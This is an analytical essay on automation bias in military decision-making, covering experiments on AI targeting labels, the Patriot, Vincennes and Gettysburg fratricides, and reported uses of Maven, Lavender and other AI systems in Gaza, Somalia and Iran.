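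In the first round, 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they decided correctly. The researchers suspected that people could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 participants. This group decided correctly less often, at 69.4% compared with 77.6%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that participants trusted what they saw themselves, and note that the briefing warned everyone that labels could be wrong. The warning cannot fully explain the result, because Holbrook's robot also said it was fallible and most people followed it anyway. The Australian participants could still see the stranger when they decided, whereas Holbrook's had only their memory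 of an image shown briefly.

Participants sometimes misjudged what they saw. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera with an unusual shape. With clear footage, military clothing and wrong labels, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% for the rifle but only 32% for the camera. Participants would therefore have shot about two-thirds of the people carrying cameras. With blurred footage, the chance of a correct decision about the camera was 20%. A label reading "camera" could have helped here, but the model estimates one average effect of labels across both objects, so it could miss a benefit that occurred only with the camera.

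The blurred round was also too small to rule out the possibility that labels help. In the clips with the rifle or camera, participants tended to make worse decisions without any label, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment is good evidence that labels do not automatically control a gunner's decision, but only weak evidence that they make no difference.

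### Why the results differ

The five experiments differ in how much participants could check and in what counted as following the advice:

| Experiment | What participants could check | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a photograph shown for 0.65 seconds | Reversals after the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft | Switches after any advice |
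| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft | Switches, and responses to right and wrong AI advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information on the target, in varying detail | Approval of strikes on AI or human intelligence |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Clear or blurred video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |

Much of the apparent difference between the robot and aircraft tasks comes from how switches were counted. Holbrook's reversal rates of 58% and 67% in the drone simulation cover only cases in which the robot disagreed. The aircraft task's switching rates of 23% for young civilians and 14% for cadets cover all rounds with advice, and random advice agrees with a participant about half the time. If people seldom switched after agreement, the rates after disagreement were about 46% and 28%, which puts the civilians' rate much closer to Holbrook's rates.

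Automation bias and aversion can also occur in the same person. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The officer approves 8 of the 10 wrong ones but rejects 15 of the 90 right ones. A researcher who examined only the wrong recommendations would correctly report strong automation bias, while one who examined only the right ones would correctly report aversion. Neither problem would be visible in the overall approval rate of 83%.

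People who can check the advice tend to move towards their own reading of the evidence. This can lower their reliance on the advice, as it may have done when the Australian gunners watched the video, or raise it, as with the detailed intelligence in *Black Box Warfare*. In the nine-country survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. This comparison is within one experiment, but the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

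High stakes do not reliably make people reject a machine's advice. Holbrook's participants usually deferred to the robot even though they saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. But they had no safe choice, because they were told that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. By contrast, withholding approval for a strike with high collateral damage can feel cautious. Holbrook's participants showed some of this caution too, as they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

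Time pressure is a poor explanation for the high reliance on advice in the drone task, because participants saw the images briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer. The aircraft task limited the time, but it changed the limit together with how much of the aircraft was visible, so it cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Feedback may matter more. Practice rounds in the aircraft task gave people a score for their own ability, and those with better scores relied less on advice. Participants in Holbrook's drone task never learned how well they or the robot were doing.

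The civilians in the drone experiment relied on the machine more than the military participants in the other experiments did, but their task was different. Only the West Point study gave soldiers and civilians the same task, so despite its confounds, it is the best evidence here that military personnel are less prone to automation bias. However, cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and the study covered only errors of commission, not omission.

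### From one session to months of use

All five experiments measured how people responded to advice during a short session. None tracked their later use of advice or let the results of their decisions affect what happened next. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the starting point of a feedback loop, and about how that starting point can shift with the information people receive or what they are told about an adviser's quality.

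An officer's initial trust in the system may matter little after a while. In the trust equation from the models above, suppose one officer starts with trust at 0.4 and another at 0.9. Both see the system perform at 0.95, and each week their trust moves a tenth of the way towards perceived performance. After 20 weeks, their trust is about 0.88 and 0.94. Researchers who surveyed them in the first week would have classed one as averse and the other as trusting, but by the twentieth week they would see almost no difference.

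That calculation assumes both officers see how well the system performs. But a strike that nobody carries out leaves no result to assess, so the averse officer could stay in the disuse trap for months. The trusting officer sees more results, but some may come from the same data as the recommendation. Survey answers from the first day cannot show which of these processes will dominate.

High volume could also change how people use explanations. An officer who reads the details carefully in a survey might skim them after several weeks of long queues, especially if the early recommendations were good. Having an explanation could then reassure the officer without prompting a check. None of these experiments tested this, but researchers could have participants use a replica like the one in *Black Box Warfare* for several weeks, plant occasional errors and record whether people still open the supporting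 information.

Organisations can also change how much people rely on an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Errors would then increase even if no individual had any automation bias. An experiment on separate individuals cannot detect this, because its participants have no commander who sets quotas or revises the rules after a month of good results.

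Finally, officers can be more reluctant to approve each attack and still approve many more attacks overall. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the first group and only 70% of the second, approved strikes would still rise from 80 to 12,775. Shereshevsky presents the growth in targets as a theoretical concern, and a force might lack the weapons or the will to attack so many. Still, researchers cannot use an approval rate from a survey to predict how much force a military will use once software supplies the targets.

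## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Those experiments ended before anyone could act on the results. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, and after each loss commanders changed what the crews could do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

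### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. With about a minute to decide, they sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes this sequence.

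The software had classified the track partly by its flight profile, using criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought these criteria should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably through a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

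The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew deciding to fire and launching the missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. So a human was probably in the loop, but had little independent information. The IFF query added less than it seemed to, because the software had already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

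Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early, and a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed the rules among the contributory factors.

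### The F-16 and the standby order

On 24 March a Patriot battery south of Najaf locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The battery's mode is uncertain. An uncorroborated report, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), says that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would have put the human out of the loop in practice.

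The F-16's attack could be a sign that pilots had stopped trusting Patriot after it shot down the Tornado. The National Interest's *Fact* describes aircrews growing tense near the batteries and some manoeuvring hard to escape a radar lock. However, the Defense Science Board says the F-16 pilot believed the target was an enemy missile system. The pilot might therefore have attacked even if the Tornado had landed safely.

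Central Command said that it was investigating the F-16 incident to identify procedural changes. The change that mattered for the next shooting was the standby order, which Hawley dates only to the period after the Tornado. The order, meant to give people a second look, created a third arrangement alongside Patriot's two usual ones:

| Software mode | Launchers | What makes the system fire at a track it classes as a ballistic missile |
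|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | A person authorises the shot |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless a person stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready |

In the third arrangement, the person's decisive act was to change the equipment's state, without reference to any particular target.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track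 was a missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the second crew saw a symbol that looked more credible than earlier false tracks. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the crew's own position. Another tab would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The battery's missiles launched before anyone could check that tab, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

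According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Central Command's summary says that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Riggs, like Hawley, describes an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automatic sequence. Hawley believes that there was no ballistic missile. Radar interference had created a false track, and the Patriot missile's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

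The standby order did not cause this loss by itself. With the launchers ready, the automatic mode would have fired at the same false track, probably sooner. The order gave people an extra chance to stop the shot, but they could lose that chance without realising it. If commanders had switched the software to semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have been harmless, because the shot would still have needed approval. But that mode would have made it harder to stop real ballistic missiles.

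The second battery's report was also weaker confirmation than it seemed. If two batteries each misread 1 track in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will misread about 1 track in 10,000. But if the same interference affects both, the second report adds almost no evidence that the first is correct.

Riggs reports that another battery, about 100 miles further south, had orders to launch at the other F/A-18, which its display also showed as a ballistic missile. Its officers had longer to examine the flight data and held their fire. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that some Patriot crews could recognise the error when they had time to look.

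### How each error changed the next decision

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of action. The units fired no more missiles in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so this doesn't show that the restriction worked.

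The crews' behaviour may have changed even faster. According to Riggs, the day after the battery shot down the F/A-18, its display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was allowed to fire, but its officers did nothing because they did not trust the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the officers would have let it through for the same reason.

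This sequence comes closer to a full feedback loop than the experiments on targeting advice do. The Tornado's loss led to the standby order, which shaped how the next shot happened, and that shot led to a stricter rule. Each response in this balancing loop also brought a new weakness. The standby order was ambiguous, and the stricter rule might have made the defence too slow. However, this is a single case with no comparison group.

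### Training, trust and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team to explain how Patriot had reached this point. The team read inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training and procedures did not reflect this. The tests could have given crews an independent measure of the system's performance, but crews judged it by its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and learned to react quickly and trust it without question.

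Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts at both the batteries and the battalion centres. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley adds that over 25 years the crews gradually went from operating the system by hand to supervising it, while training and staffing stayed much the same.

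Vane had described the problem to Hawley as a lack of vigilance and an absolute trust in automation. The 2003 shootings fit absolute trust much better, because both crews noticed the tracks promptly and acted within a minute or so, but failed to doubt what they saw. Hawley's team started from Vane's diagnosis and already knew the outcome, so its explanation is a plausible reconstruction rather than a test.

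The Army then added satellite radio at battalion level and improved the classification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also taught trainees to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, Hawley found that training had not become much longer and that crews still changed jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

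### USS Vincennes and the Navy's approach

On 3 July 1988, 15 years before the Patriot shootings, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. People have cited the case as an example both of trusting a machine too much and of rejecting correct data. According to later analysis summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system worked properly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

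Following the machine's data would have saved the airliner, so over-trust in the machine was not the cause. The crew seem to have missed the data rather than rejected it. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier. They may have seen what they expected to see. To tell whether operators misread the data or disbelieved it, an investigator would need to know what each one looked at and when, because a system's recorded data can show only what was available to them.

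Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case in a wider comparison of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things, but the Army's organisation favoured decisions made by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions made by people. The table adds details from Hawley and Riggs.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
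| Automatic settings | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Crews can activate separate rules for IFF queries, identification and firing |
| Staffing | Two soldiers at a battery's control station | Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track |
| Training | Drills, and trust in the system | Continuous practice, with warnings that IFF may fail |

The comparison shows that crews can supervise similar technology in different ways. It is weaker evidence about which way is safer, because Patriot batteries and warships work in different conditions and Kahn and colleagues do not compare errors per engagement. Their main example of Navy training is a manual from 1991, so it cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained three years earlier. Under the manual, crews must get more aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer an IFF query, but if time is short, they must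 assume that the contact is an enemy. A Patriot crew reasoned in much the same way about the Tornado.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after hours of attacks by Houthi forces from Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected safely. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis of the Navy's redacted report, puts the first shot about a minute after the cruiser detected the two tracks and the second about 40 seconds later. The ship's commanding officer decided to fire, so a human was in the loop.

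The crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation calls this "expectation and false belief". But IFF had failed about 11 times a day during the previous week, according to Shukla. It had failed and been reset five times in the last five hours, and nobody had reported this up the chain of command.

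The Navy's investigation is therefore relevant to reliance. The crew relied on the absence of a friendly signal, which was meaningful only if the IFF equipment was working. They did not follow a wrong recommendation to fire. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know that IFF was faulty. Their reliance on it was understandable given what they knew. Others on the ship had information that would have lowered the watch team's trust in IFF, much as Patriot's testers had known about that system's classification errors.

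Under the strike group's system of "command by negation", the cruiser could act unless a superior stopped it, so the superior supervised the cruiser's crew much as a person on the loop supervises a machine. Air Force Times reports that the watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, but the cruiser had fired both missiles within about one minute. Such a veto works only if the supervisor can understand the situation faster than the subordinate can act.

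Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says that an operator on the cruiser recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. This account needs confirmation, but it fits one of the causes listed in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Navy also lists too little training with the rest of the group, and The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days.

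The shooting counts against the idea that a culture of human decision-making is enough, because several trained people can misread a situation in the same way as easily as two can. Shukla says the group afterwards cut its flights sharply and tightened its missile-defence procedures, which again looks like a balancing response. The Navy also found that the IFF fault affected other ships. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Because it redacted many of the report's conclusions, outsiders cannot tell whether it also changed who may authorise a shot.

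### Successful decisions and hindsight

Inquiries are good at establishing what orders were given, what the displays showed and what state the equipment was in. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and could show which IFF codes the battery lacked. There is less evidence on the F/A-18. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

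Accident inquiries provide much less evidence of how often the same arrangement worked than of how it failed. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were errors. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to about 1 in every 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct, because with so many friendly flights and only nine missiles, even a very rare mistake about aircraft can account for a large share of the shots.

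Crews also dismissed many false alarms that no inquiry examined. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, and crews fired at two, they correctly held fire 99% of the time. That would be evidence against the claim that they trusted the system without question. But some false tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide, so the true figure could be much lower. An investigator would need to know how many false tracks crews rejected before and after the standby order, and how long crews took to reject them, to judge whether the order helped.

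Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Gettysburg investigation likewise judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available", although it also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the crew could not help. Hawley's 1992 warning avoids this problem because it came before the shootings. But Hawley says that such research in general can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than when or how often they will occur.

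## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Investigators of the Patriot and Aegis shootings could question the crews and examine their equipment. Outsiders know much less about the software that armed forces now use to find targets on the ground. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who quote unnamed officials, and those forces deny or withhold many of the details. Targeting staff may also face a list of hundreds of buildings or people, whereas a Patriot crew judged one radar track at a time.

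### Maven and the speed of targeting

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which analysts had previously searched by eye. Staff now use the Maven Smart System, an interface from the software company Palantir that combines video with satellite images, infrared readings and location data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a display on which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones, such as civilian infrastructure. The software does much of the sensing and analysis and narrows the options. Officers then decide what to do, and a person remains in the loop for the strike itself.

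Several people are supposed to check a target before that point. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies data on possible targets, and officers at the command running the war must verify it. If the data is old, they should compare it with recent satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, mentions a further, optional step called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

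Published figures on Maven's accuracy mostly measure how well it recognises objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are for models that are now old, and even in 2024 the director of the agency that helps run Maven claimed that its models matched or beat people. Neither the figures nor the director's claim covers whether a correctly located building was still a military one, which was the most important question in Iran.

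Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output was the same, each person handled 100 times as many targets, and someone who once had an hour for each would now have 36 seconds. The time available for judgement may have fallen far less than this, because software can take over copying data between systems without reducing the time people have to judge each target. The comparison is based on output and does not count errors.

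*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

### Gaza: short reviews and movable thresholds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Everyone above a chosen score became a potential target, and an officer approved each name. By +972's account, the officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats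 +972's main findings, that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

According to the officers, this practice began about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let units adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind each name. One check therefore led to much less checking, which is a link in the trust loop. A random sample is a sound way to measure accuracy, but the result applies only to the scores sampled. One officer told +972 that when targets ran short, units attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors kept demanding more targets.

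Suppose that 1,000 people score above the original cut-off and 100 of them are civilians. A lower cut-off adds another 1,000, of whom 300 are civilians. The error rate has doubled to 20%, but anyone still relying on the first sample will estimate it at 10%.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two descriptions of the software may be compatible, since a database that ranks people by matching their features already does part of an analyst's work. The claims about how officers reviewed targets are harder to reconcile. Logs of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would settle the disagreement, but the military has not published any. In the *Black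 Box Warfare* experiment, Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when software proposed them. That fits the denial a little better, but the participants were not under pressure to produce more targets.

Identification errors can also explain only part of the harm to civilians. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024 found that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. In 100 strikes on names from a list with a 10% error rate, 10 targets would be wrongly identified, while the order would let officers risk up to 2,000 bystanders' lives. Actual bystander deaths would be lower, because many strikes would not come near the limit. But perfect identification would not reduce the deaths that commanders had decided to accept.

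The same investigation found that the military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Staff could have learned from such reviews that the error rate had changed. Without them, the first sample could remain the army's only measure of accuracy, however much the cut-off changed.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, looked for the effect of Maven in casualty records from US strikes in Somalia, one of the first places where the military used the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates its arrival there to December 2017, citing the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

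| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that hurt civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, could be chance, because the first period had only 64 strikes.

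The rules also changed in 2017, when the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Nation explains that US Africa Command could then attack anyone it considered a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Other agencies had less say before an attack. According to Bot Mutiny, the old rules had required near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military was also making more use of private contractors.

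Looser rules would have increased the number of strikes even without new software. The rules and the software may also have reinforced each other, since software that finds more people has a larger effect when the rules allow attacks on more of them. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects. Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is suitably limited. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures do not support that either.

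The comparison would now be harder to repeat. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Its staff may still compile them, but outsiders can no longer see whether the results of one year's strikes affect how it conducts the next year's.

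### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

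The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it later had public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. The US target data still labelled the building as military.

Much of the rest comes from people familiar with an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. A letter from senators, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press reports that an analyst noted the apparent change to a school in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

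Senior commanders may also have been warned. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July, reported that they had bypassed alerts about out-of-date intelligence to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets.

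Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, had trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts can be true, because the mistake began in an old record and Maven passed it on in a form that staff trusted. Such mistakes also occur without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on old maps. The agency's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

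In the reports about alerts and about Maven, staff supposedly accepted the software's recommendations, yet commanders overrode its warnings. Simple over-trust in the software does not seem to explain both decisions. Both made the strikes faster, so time pressure, as in the model of an overloaded reviewer, might explain Minab better than trust does. A trust survey at Central Command would not have detected that pressure.

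A shortage of people may have contributed. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Yet people who have worked in the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented casualties in Iran. The military was short of targeting staff before the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for this work in 2017, after the military had spent years concentrating on counterterrorism. Software that lets fewer people produce more targets could weaken the case for fixing this shortage, though automation did not cause it.

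Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is consistent with the Pentagon's description of its procedures. Even if he is right, a commander who saw only the military label would have approved the target in good faith. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned more generally that human approval might not ensure control.

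The investigating officer submitted findings in April. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command responded to the error by working with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public sources and follow stricter procedures for updating the information on a planned target before a strike. These changes are meant to create a balancing loop, in which an error leads to more checking and so to fewer errors.

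Whether it works depends on what people do with the time and confidence it gives them. In a hypothetical month, staff receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which rest on outdated intelligence. They review them all and catch half of the errors, so 10 get through. The new software then flags 16 of the 20. The outcome depends on how staff respond:

| Response to the new software | Recommendations | Errors that get through |
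|---|---:|---:|
| Staff review everything as before | 1,000 | 2 |
| Staff stop reviewing what it does not flag | 1,000 | 4 |
| Staff stop reviewing this and handle three times as many | 3,000 | 12 |

In the last row, the error rate is 0.4%, compared with 1% before the change, so every report on the software's quality would look good. But the number of wrong strikes would have risen from 10 to 12. The new check would have weakened the loop between errors and checking while strengthening the loop between speed and the number of targets.

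Adding a check also helps less if it uses the same source as the recommendation, as with the two Patriot batteries whose matching reports may have come from the same interference. Public maps and recent images are useful because they do not come from the military database, and at Minab either might have shown a school.

The changes leave two weaknesses in place. Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the official database, so another system that uses the database can repeat the same mistake. The commanders at Minab also reportedly bypassed the alerts they already had, and another flag will make no difference if the same officers can dismiss it for the same reason.

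The people who needed to learn from the error may not have received the findings either. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while its commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. The military also skipped the standard third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official gave a different account, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. On either account, the full findings were slow to reach the people choosing the next targets.

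Public evidence shows that the error led to changes in the software and procedures, but not that these changes have reduced errors. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect old intelligence to cause deadly mistakes. The response also makes the command depend more on the same software. The Pentagon had already made Maven a permanent programme in March, a month before it received the findings on Minab.

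### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also introduce its own errors. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) recounts a September CNN report, attributed to four unnamed sources, that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. US forces prepared to intercept the ship after an intelligence report said it was carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. Officials then found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst who wrote the report. Keating notes that military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

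Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN did not establish how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst might have accepted its answer without checking, or checked it against sources that happened to agree. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that even before AI, bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

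It is also unclear how officials discovered the mistake. If a routine check caught it, the incident is evidence that review catches such errors, although dangerously late. If someone just happened to recognise the cargo, other false reports are more likely to have got through.

### When every target is lawful

So far, the harm has involved mistakes or permissive rules. International law scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that AI can erode restraint even if it makes no errors and every target is lawful. The difficulty of finding targets limits how much a military attacks. Software that supplies targets in large numbers removes that limit, and commanders may then attack targets they would once have left alone.

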